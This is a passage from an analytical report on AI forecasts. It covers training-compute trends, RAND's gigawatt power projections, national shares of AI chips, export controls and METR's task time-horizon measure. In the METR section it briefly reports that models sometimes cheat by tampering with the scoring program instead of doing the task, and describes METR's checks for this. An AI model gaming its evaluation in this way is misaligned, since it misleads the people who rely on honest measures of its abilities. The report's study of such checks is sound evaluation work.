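Direct official use of the brief is hard to find. OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), a guide for governments, lists Lohn among its contributors. Its executive summary cites OpenAI and Sevilla's team on how compute has grown by a factor of hundreds of thousands since 2012, but omits the brief's argument that such growth could not last, which a government planning its national computing capacity would also have needed.

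CSET shortened its own finding in two ways. One CSET summary accurately gives the 3.4-month doubling time and calls "this trendline" unsustainable. When announcing a later event on compute as a policy lever, CSET wrote that growth in the computing needs of the largest models "is slowing down." The growth rate had fallen, but few readers would guess that those needs were still growing fivefold a year.

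Another CNAS report, which credits Lohn and Musser, made better use of the idea. It projected training compute into the 2040s with high and low estimates, and separately showed how cost and hardware limits would hold back the growth.

### From chips to gigawatts

RAND's report, *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, is by Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim. The reasoning behind this kind of estimate takes only one line:

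power needed = number of chips × power per chip × overhead

The power per chip includes the chip's share of the server around it, which comes to about 1.3 kilowatts for Nvidia's H100. A million H100s therefore need about 1.3 gigawatts. The overhead covers cooling and losses in converting electricity. Epoch's default overhead factor for the largest cloud companies is 1.2, which brings the facility's total to about 1.6 gigawatts, roughly twice San Diego's average draw of 0.8 gigawatts.

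Analysts project AI's electricity demand by extending the growth of the chip supply and adjusting for changes in how much power each chip uses. RAND's newsletter *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) reports the RAND team's main estimates, which assume that the supply of AI chips will keep growing exponentially. AI data centers could need 10 gigawatts of additional capacity in 2025, more than Utah's total. Their total need was 21 gigawatts in 2025 and could reach 68 gigawatts by 2027 and 327 gigawatts by 2030. RAND also estimated that training at a single site would require 1 gigawatt by 2028 and 8 gigawatts by 2030 if training kept growing, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

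### The RAND figures against 2026 data

The first gigawatt site arrived early. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. These figures leave out cooling. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle might be below a gigawatt. RAND's figure was also for training, whereas a site can run many jobs at once. Even so, a developer could probably devote a gigawatt to training in one place well before 2028.

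An older trend would have given a better date. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of leading systems had doubled about every 13 months, from 13 megawatts in 2019 to an estimated 300 megawatts at Colossus in March 2025. If that trend continued, the leading system would need a gigawatt around the start of 2027.

It is too early to judge the figure of 8 gigawatts by 2030. The largest site Epoch AI expects is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts in 2028. That site would have to grow about 3.5-fold in two years to reach 8 gigawatts. But Epoch lists only sites where construction has begun, so its list is of little use for predicting 2030. In a separate forecast, Epoch gave a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest training run of 2030.

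The evidence for the world total is rougher but fits RAND's path fairly well. Growth at a constant rate from 21 gigawatts in 2025 to 68 in 2027 would reach about 38 in 2026. Galileo Research (2026) attributes to Epoch a figure of about 30 gigawatts in May 2026, without stating what it includes. Chip sales provide a check. Epoch's analysis in *Largest AI Data Center* counts AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s sold through 2025. If they were all H100s, they would need 32 to 37 gigawatts, depending on the overhead. The true figure is probably lower because newer chips do more work per watt.

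RAND's projection for 2027 requires AI power capacity to grow about 1.8-fold a year. Epoch found that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The two rates are consistent if computing per watt across the chips in use grows about 1.4-fold a year, which seems plausible. So the 68 gigawatts could well be about right.

Electricity statistics are a poor check on these numbers because they cover all data centers and measure consumption instead of capacity. *AI for AI* (2026) reports that US data centers used more than 200 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 4.8% of the country's electricity. That is an average draw of about 23 gigawatts, which includes power for email and video streaming as well as AI.

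### How much depends on the growth rate

A quantity that doubles every year is 32 times its starting size after five years, while one that grows 2.5-fold a year is about 98 times. The second growth factor is only a quarter larger than the first, but the result is three times as large. By contrast, if the starting figure is a quarter too high, the result is a quarter too high, however many years pass.

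RAND's figures for 2025 and 2030 imply growth by a factor of about 1.73 a year. In the table, the starting point stays at 21 gigawatts and only the growth rate changes.

| Yearly growth | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 47 GW | 159 GW |
| 1.73-fold | 63 GW | 325 GW |
| 2-fold | 84 GW | 672 GW |
| 2.5-fold | 131 GW | 2,051 GW |

The figures for 2027 differ by less than a factor of three, and those for 2030 by a factor of 13. RAND's estimate for 2027 therefore deserves much more trust than its estimate for 2030, although the newsletter gives them in consecutive sentences and in the same tone. Someone who mistook growth in computing capacity, recently about 2.5-fold a year, for growth in power would get the figures in the last row. The 2030 figure in that row is more than 22 times the record peak demand on Texas's main grid.

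CSET's dates were so stable because Lohn and Musser asked when a very fast trend would hit a limit, and raising that limit tenfold delays the date only a little. RAND instead asked how large a quantity would be in a given year, and small changes in the growth rate change that answer a great deal.

Other estimates for 2030 are well below RAND's. Epoch AI thought it plausible that AI capacity worldwide would exceed 100 gigawatts. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote that AI's power needs could grow by more than 130 gigawatts. London Economics International (2025), a consultancy working for the Southern Environmental Law Center, also estimated power demand from chip supply, but assumed that supply would grow by only 10.7% a year. At that rate, worldwide demand could grow by only 63 gigawatts through 2030, compared with 306 in RAND's figures. CIO Dive reported that forecasts for the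 US grid alone would have required 90% of the world's chips. The consultancy rightly noted that developers request grid connections in several places for the same facility, which inflates forecasts that add up requests. But 10.7% already looks much too low, because computing capacity rose 2.6-fold and better chips probably explain only part of that rise.

### How the condition got lost

RAND's figure of 68 gigawatts is conditional on the chip supply continuing to grow exponentially. RAND's own newsletter, sent two weeks after the report, left out this condition. It said that data centers "could need" this much power, so readers could tell that the figure was uncertain but not what it depended on. In the next paragraph, RAND asked how to "meet this demand." TweakTown, a website for computer hardware enthusiasts, kept the condition because it stayed close to RAND's summary.

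The clearest official use of RAND's projection is in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Citing the RAND report, it says that AI data centers will likely reach 21 gigawatts in 2025, and gives 68 gigawatts for 2027 and up to 327 for 2030, driven by continued growth. The ITU report keeps nearly all of RAND's wording but presents continued growth as a cause rather than an assumption. Its readers are therefore told that the chip supply will keep growing at that rate, which the RAND report leaves open to question.

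RAND researchers Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues (2025), including Pilz and Heim, sent *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* to the White House's science office while it was preparing an AI action plan. The paper gives their priorities for expanding energy capacity. The submission does not show that the plan's drafters relied on the gigawatt figures.

At the House Oversight subcommittee hearing *America's AI Moonshot*, the opening statement used Department of Energy figures instead of RAND's. According to the Tech Policy Press transcript, the speaker said data centers consumed about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and expected the share to rise to between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. That range came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play* (2026) uses the RAND report fairly, citing its projection as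 a higher one alongside the Berkeley range and calling future demand highly uncertain.

The condition disappears easily because a summary is shorter without it and still sounds the same. "If the chip supply keeps growing, AI will need 68 gigawatts" is close to arithmetic, and it can be true even if the growth stops. To support the claim that AI will need 68 gigawatts, RAND would have had to show that the growth is likely to continue. The policy advice also encourages the unconditional reading, because there is little point in speeding up permits for power plants unless the demand is likely to appear.

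In RAND's case, the chip supply can keep growing at this rate only if somebody builds the power plants and grid connections, since companies won't go on buying chips they can't plug in. The 327 gigawatts are therefore closer to what the industry would want without constraints than to what it will use. CSET inferred that its trend would break because extending it produced an absurd figure, while RAND took its own very large figure and asked how the country could supply that much power. Deciding which response is right requires separate evidence about the limits on growth, because an exponential curve doesn't include them.

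The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) notes that overestimating electricity demand leads to overinvestment that customers pay for, while underestimating it raises the risk of blackouts. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, explains that utilities in some regions pay generators a fee based on forecast demand, so a forecast can raise household bills before anyone has built a data center.

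### What a range of scenarios would have changed

If CSET had added a second line with a six-month doubling time, its brief would have shown training compute growing about a thousandfold in the five years after GPT-3. It actually grew about 1,600-fold. Policymakers would still have learned that the 3.4-month doubling trend was over, but also that very large increases could follow it.

Some analysts publish alternative scenarios for electricity demand. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) gives a baseline in which data centers use 10% of US power generation in 2030, and a second case with 30% faster growth in which they use 14%. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), labels its figure of more than 80 gigawatts of new US demand as a high-growth scenario. With several cases, officials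 can separate the decisions that make sense in all of them from those that make sense in only one. For example, simpler permitting is useful whether demand is 159 gigawatts or 672, but a fleet of new gas plants, which customers will be paying off for decades, is a good investment only if demand is high.

Even when forecasts are given as a range, people may use them carelessly. Latitude Media reported that House members at one hearing cited growth rates for US electricity demand ranging from 5% to 20% a year. Over five years, the first rate raises demand by 28% and the second by 149%, so members could choose the rate that suited their argument. The America First Policy Institute cited a Department of Energy finding that projections of added US data center demand by 2030 range from about 35 to 108 gigawatts, then wrote that "the direction is clear." Utilities need to know the size of the increase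 as well as its direction to decide how many plants to build.

Scenarios are more useful when each one includes a number that officials can check before the end date. RAND's path requires AI power capacity to grow about 1.8-fold a year until 2027. If chip sales and new data centers imply growth closer to 1.5-fold, the 2030 figure falls by roughly half. A regulator could know that years before approving the last power plant.

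## National shares of computing power

The world's stock of AI chips is growing fast, and officials want to know how much of it their country has. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues, reports that the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the AI systems they found in public sources. They estimated that these systems made up only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. People in Washington usually cite the figure as the American share of all the world's AI computing power.

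### Finding and measuring the systems

No public register lists all the world's AI supercomputers. The best-known ranking, the Top500, depends on voluntary entries, and cloud companies have little reason to interrupt a machine's paid work to run the ranking's test. Pilz's team therefore searched the web for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025. The searches returned more than 20,000 websites, from which the team used GPT-4o to extract system names and chip counts. This left about 2,500 candidates, which the team checked by hand. Two Chinese-language analysts ran separate searches for systems in China and Hong Kong.

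To count, a system had to stand on a single campus, use chips suited to training large AI models, and, when it started up, have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at that time. The team excluded 355 of the full dataset's 825 entries, including 113 that were still only plans, and calculated national shares from the other 470.

The performance figure is a simple product:

performance = number of chips × advertised peak speed per chip

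An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Colossus had 200,000 H100s and similar chips in March 2025, so its theoretical peak was about 2 × 10^20 operations a second. Real systems run slower than their theoretical peak, and those with Chinese chips probably fall further short than most because their software is less mature.

In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset, China had about 15%, and the European Union had about 5%.

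### What the dataset missed

Pilz's team checked its dataset's coverage against outside estimates of how many chips companies had made and bought. The dataset included 20% to 37% of all H100s, but less than 4% of the chips that Google designs for itself. It had 43% of Meta's H100s and none of Apple's.

The gaps were worst for Chinese companies. Nvidia had made about a million H20s, a weaker chip designed for sale in China, but the analysis included none of them. It covered about 3% of the chips attributed to ByteDance and none of Tencent's. Chinese announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, lump several sites together, or count server racks instead. Owners also have reasons to withhold details, since earlier announcements had led to US sanctions and some companies may be using smuggled chips. Pilz's team withheld its method for finding Chinese systems because Chinese websites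 cited in past reports had been altered or replaced with malware.

Even so, the team thought its total for China was about as complete as its total for the world. The market research firm IDC had estimated China's total 16-bit computing capacity, and the dataset contained 10% to 20% of that estimate in each year from 2020 to 2024. This coverage is possible even though ByteDance and Tencent are nearly absent, because the team recorded some Chinese systems by their reported performance without knowing which chips they used. But the check relies on one firm's estimate, and the team found no equivalent for the United States.

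### A share of known systems and a share of all systems

Low coverage distorts national shares only when the team finds a larger fraction of one country's capacity than of another's. If it had found exactly 15% of every country's capacity, the shares would be correct.

Suppose the team found 100 units of computing power, with 75 in the United States, 15 in China and 10 elsewhere. If these were 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese capacity and 15% of the rest, the true amounts would be 75 ÷ 0.20 = 375 units, 15 ÷ 0.10 = 150 units and 10 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 67 units. The United States would have 375 of 592 units, or 63%. If the team had instead found 10% of American capacity and 20% of Chinese capacity, the American share would be 84%.

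| Coverage: US, China, elsewhere | True US share | True Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, 15%, 15% | 75% | 15% |
| 20%, 10%, 15% | 63% | 25% |
| 10%, 20%, 15% | 84% | 8% |

Overall coverage is between 10% and 20% in all three rows, so the team's estimate of its coverage is consistent with all of them. IDC's figures are evidence against the middle row, since they put coverage of China at 20% in 2024.

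Better evidence came later from a different method. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. The claim of "about three quarters" therefore looks roughly right, though the original dataset was too limited to establish it.

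### What officials and others made of it

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, used the figure in its January 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The main text states that as of May 2025 the United States had "about 74 percent of the world's compute capacity for AI." The council cited Epoch's short article on national shares and the longer study behind it. It mentioned that the dataset covers only about 10% to 20% of global performance in a note under a chart, but not in the main text, so anyone who copies the sentence without the chart will omit that limit.

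The same note lists the dates when the United States introduced and tightened its export controls on chips for China. In Pilz's data, China's share rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% in early 2022, then fell to 15%. The team wasn't sure that the 40% peak was real and thought low coverage might have produced it. If so, much of the fall wasn't real either, but a reader who sees the dates under the falling share will naturally credit the controls for it.

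By February, the wording had drifted further. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, said that the United States "currently controls about 75% of global frontier AI compute." The data were almost a year old and described where machines were located. Location doesn't establish control, since a Chinese company can rent a machine in Virginia and an American company can own one in Malaysia.

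Federal Reserve staff (2026) were more careful with Epoch's data. They wrote that the Chinese figures covered verified systems and should be read as lower bounds, and they left China out of a chart of planned clusters because too little was known. The warning is right about China's total, but China's *share* is not necessarily a lower bound, because the American total is incomplete too.

### Units for comparing chips

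Pilz's team gave totals in two units, and the American lead depends on which one a reader picks. In 16-bit operations per second, the United States had 4.8 times as much as China. In H100-equivalents, it had 850,000 against 110,000, or 7.7 times as much. (The study's text also says "almost 9 times," which matches neither.)

An H100-equivalent is the amount of computing that one H100 can do. Analysts usually calculate it by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but some chips have no 8-bit mode, so analysts use their 16-bit speed instead. These chips count for half as much in H100-equivalents as they would if both chips were measured on 16-bit numbers. When the unit changed, the Chinese total shrank much more than the American one, probably because the Chinese systems in the dataset had more such chips.

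According to Epoch AI, the conversion is most accurate for training. When a chip runs a finished model, its performance often depends more on how fast it can move data in and out of memory than on its raw computing power. The H20, for example, has about a seventh of the H100's computing power, but it runs some models about as well.

H100-equivalents also make totals from different sources look comparable when they aren't. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranked countries using Epoch's dataset and gave the United States 39.7 million H100-equivalents. Voronoi, a data graphics site, published figures that put the United Arab Emirates second with more than 23 million and China far behind with 400,000. But companies had sold only 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide through 2025. The ranking almost certainly counted planned sites as existing ones, which also lowered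 the American share to "nearly half."

Chip sales can be used to estimate computing power without locating each data center. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply most of the world's AI computing power. Sales figures show who bought the chips, though some chips wait months for installation and others are resold. Using this method, Epoch AI estimated that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This share includes the companies' data centers abroad, so it measures something different from the 72% located in the United States.

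China's share of the world's computing power depends heavily on smuggling. Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled computing power twice, once from evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain and once from evidence of their resale inside China. The two estimates overlapped, and their combined range was 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's computing power. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of all the computing power sold worldwide. Without the smuggled chips, China's share would be between 6% and 7%.

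Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. In *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China bypasses US sanctions through clouds"), the Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put the computing power China accesses through foreign clouds at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026. That is about half the stock inside China at the end of 2025, and a count by location assigns it to other countries.

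US export rules use yet another unit, total processing performance. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number:

H100 on 16-bit numbers: 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800
H100 on 8-bit numbers: 1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The two results agree, so the choice of precision matters less than it does for H100-equivalents. The October 2023 export rules set their main threshold at a total processing performance of 4,800. The H20 scores around 2,300, so Nvidia could design it for China under those rules even though it was good at running models. The unit measures a single chip, so regulators can use it to decide what a company may export, but it doesn't measure a country's total computing power.

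### Horinger and Colossus 2

Power capacity is the easiest measure to check from outside, since satellites can photograph cooling equipment. But it is a poor guide to computing power when one country's chips are less efficient than another's. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

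Cottier and Bye first counted the cooling units on Horinger's roofs and estimated how much heat these could remove, which gave 286 megawatts for four buildings. Three of the four appeared to be running, based on vapor above one building's cooling towers and the colored ghost images that spinning fans leave in satellite photos. They then estimated which chips were inside from what Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened, arriving at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) adds that only about 76% of the area's racks were reportedly occupied, so the three buildings count for 170 megawatts.

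The figures for Colossus 2 are more certain because SpaceX disclosed its chip numbers in a regulatory filing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives the details.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 113,000 | 440,000 | 26% |
| Power for computing | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| Estimated capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 18% |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |

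Horinger has a quarter as many chips as the other site but only a fourteenth of its computing power, because its chips are less powerful. Huawei's 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times. Horinger also needs about two and a half times as much electricity for each unit of computing. The last row is the most useful for judging which site could train the larger model, and the second row is the most useful for a grid planner.

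The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That is 3% to 13% of Colossus 2, so even the top of the range is lower than the percentage based on power. The power figures are also uncertain, since another Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, which would make Horinger 14% of its size by power.

Neither site is representative of its country's overall computing power. On the customs-based estimate, China has received about 14% as much AI computing power as the United States since 2022, twice what the 7% figure would suggest. China's capacity is spread over smaller sites, and two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. A headline saying that one data center "reveals" China's gap is therefore only loosely accurate.

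Huawei can come out ahead of Nvidia in a comparison of complete systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, Huawei's system outperforms Nvidia's by linking 384 chips, compared with Nvidia's 72, but uses four times the power.

### The export-control debate

The United States restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of CSET had already argued in 2020 that advanced chip production was concentrated in the United States and a few allied democracies, which gave those countries a chance to control exports. In the supercomputer study, Pilz, Heim and their coauthors predicted that the United States would probably keep its lead for at least six more years, partly because it controls key points in the chip supply chain.

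Supporters of export controls can cite several of Epoch AI's estimates. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. They said export controls caused much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Epoch AI found that smuggling in ten times as much usable memory as China's entire domestic supply that year would raise this to only about 11%.

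The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping export controls. It says that Huawei would make less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. It also warns against selling China the H200, a version of the H100 with better memory, because three million of them would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The scale is plausible, since Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, and three million H200s would provide more than four times as much computing power.

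Critics of the controls point to how Chinese companies have responded to the chip shortage. China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it no longer needs imported chips for large-scale training, which the controls were meant to prevent. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips starting to run popular models and beginning to train new ones, and suggests that the field could come to center on China. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026), published in Singapore's Straits Times, argues that China's huge power buildout could help it narrow the gap, because inefficient chips are less of a handicap when there is enough electricity.

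These examples show that Chinese companies can adapt, but not how difficult it is for them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* acknowledges the adaptation but reports that DeepSeek still ran most of its models' work on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed training of its next model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on paper, but its software remained buggy and poorly documented.

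The two sides mostly accept the same numbers. They disagree about what would have happened without the controls, and a count of chips cannot answer that. A wide gap might mean that the controls work, or that Huawei would have been far behind anyway. A growing domestic industry might be a response to the controls, or something Beijing would have paid for regardless. (How far Chinese *models* trail American ones is a separate question, and that gap is much smaller.)

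The smuggling estimate is better evidence about the export controls than the national shares are, because companies rarely smuggle chips they can buy openly. If a third of China's computing power was really smuggled in, the controls were keeping Chinese companies from openly buying chips they wanted, but failing to stop many chips from getting in. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concludes that Washington needs know-your-customer rules, which would require sellers to check who is using the chips.

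The Council of Economic Advisers used the 74% figure differently, in a report that presents American computing power as a strength to build on, including through technology exports. The report also notes that almost all Chinese AI models are trained on American hardware. Supporters of the controls and exporters can both cite that dependence, the former as leverage and the latter as a market worth keeping.

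To decide on a particular chip sale, officials need a narrower calculation of how much it would increase China's computing power relative to that of the United States. At the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents and the United States had perhaps 14.5 million, if it held 72% of the world's total. Adding three million H200s would have raised China's stock from about a seventh of the American stock to about a third. The effect in 2026 would be smaller because the American stock is growing quickly. Officials can adjust the calculation for the number of chips in the proposed sale.

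## How METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete

Officials want to know what AI models can do, as well as what chips, electricity and training compute go into them. METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of this ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed it because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. The length of a task is easier to interpret than a score of 60% on a programming test, because most people have some sense of the difference between a ten-minute job and a day's work.

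A 50% horizon of two hours means that a model is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Tasks, testers and runs

METR first assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than a day. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result without human judgment.

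A long task has to be a single piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour math problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour by working at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR then pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. People typically make about four attempts at each task. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average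 is two and a half.

When a task has no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29% of the 228 in the version it analyzes, or about 66.

To test a model, METR connects it to software that lets it run commands and use tools. Staff adjust this setup on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in the main set, for a total of a thousand runs or more. In theory these runs take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks and some tasks need repairs, so an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

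Models sometimes cheat, for example by tampering with the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to look for cheating in the records of the runs. Several reviewers then check the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. This review relies on judgment, and it matters more as models get better at finding shortcuts.

### From successes to a curve

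At this point METR has a list of successes and failures, each with the human time for the task. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a person needs to do the task. The fraction p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of success, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The constants α and β differ from model to model. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, every doubling of task length multiplies the odds by the same factor.

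METR also reduces the weight of groups of similar tasks, so that a model can't gain too much from one trick that works on all of them. A group of nine related tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

METR's first published values for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. These two points determine the curve. Between 25 minutes and 137 minutes, task length doubles 2.45 times, while the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1. Each doubling therefore multiplies the odds by about 0.57.

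An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings beyond the 50% point. The odds of success are therefore 0.57 raised to the power 1.81, or about 0.36, which is a 26% chance. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Time a human expert needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
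| 40 hours | 9% |

A model can therefore fail at tasks shorter than its horizon and complete longer ones. GPT-5 was likely to fail one time in three at one-hour tasks, which is too often for many uses, but it had a fair chance of completing a full day's work.

Near the 50% time horizon, a model may consistently succeed on some tasks and consistently fail on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across many models. If each run were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have ended in all successes or all failures, but 83% did. A manager who tries GPT-5 on a particular two-hour job will probably get a similar result the next time, and so can learn more from testing it on their own work than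 from the average success rate.

The curve can also produce numbers that the data don't support. Extended to 99% success, GPT-5's curve gives a horizon of about 29 seconds. METR does not publish such figures. In a note on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors at METR estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no scoring errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would never reach 99%.

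Even the 80% horizon depends partly on results for much harder tasks, since the curve has only two constants. If GPT-5's 50% point stayed the same while its success rate on eight-hour tasks rose from 26% to 35%, the curve would flatten. The 80% horizon would then drop from 25 minutes to about 8, even though the model had lost no ability on short tasks. In a real fit, the results on short tasks would limit this effect, but the METR author confirmed that improvement on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. The author called the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" and recommended a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

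### The trend over release dates

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and draws a straight line through the leading models. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. In the first version of this analysis, published in March 2025, the doubling time was seven months, which amounts to a more than thousandfold increase over six years.

The exponential pattern is a finding rather than an assumption of the method. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. METR also tried a straight line on an ordinary scale and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. The exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than either.

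The same paper also gave a shorter doubling time of about four months, based on the most recent models. Both numbers are still cited, which has confused reports of later results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave four months as the original chart's finding. Readers who compare the latest update with that number will see little change, while those who compare it with seven months will think the pace of progress has almost doubled.

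METR treats the slope as its main result, along with an extrapolation that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. It considers the level for any single model less important. People who cite the chart tend to quote the newest model's horizon instead.

### How far the levels have moved

In late 2025, METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping. It redraws the tasks at random many times, fits a new curve each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The METR author wrote that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

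Earlier confidence intervals usually ranged from about half the estimate to about double it. GPT-5's first published horizon was 25% longer than the 1 hour 50 minutes measured for the previous leader, Grok 4. Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the estimates for individual models, because the same tasks tend to be hard for all of them. Even so, a 25% gap is weak evidence that one model is better.

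The intervals had become so wide because METR was running out of long tasks. The first version of the suite had about 170 tasks, and only 14 of them took people eight hours or more. Success on one more of those 14 would raise a model's rate on them by seven percentage points. *How to game the METR plot* argued that a model could move up the chart by getting a few of the longest tasks right, through luck or because its training happened to resemble them. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 as an example, noting that the model still did poorly on tasks of two to four hours. This criticism is sound for any single model but less persuasive as an explanation of the trend, since newer models would have to keep getting lucky for years.

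In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks in the suite to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours to 31. One more success on those long tasks now raised a model's success rate on them by about three percentage points, and the confidence intervals around recent models' time horizons narrowed.

The revision also changed the estimates for individual models. GPT-5's horizon rose by roughly half, from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3.4 hours, although the model had not changed. METR attributed such changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software. Comparing GPT-5's old estimate with a newer model's revised one would therefore overstate the progress between them.

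Time Horizon 1.1 was useful for only a short time. Three weeks after its release, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. Cotra, who works at METR, said not to take the figure literally. There were few very long tasks, and their human times were more often estimates than measurements.

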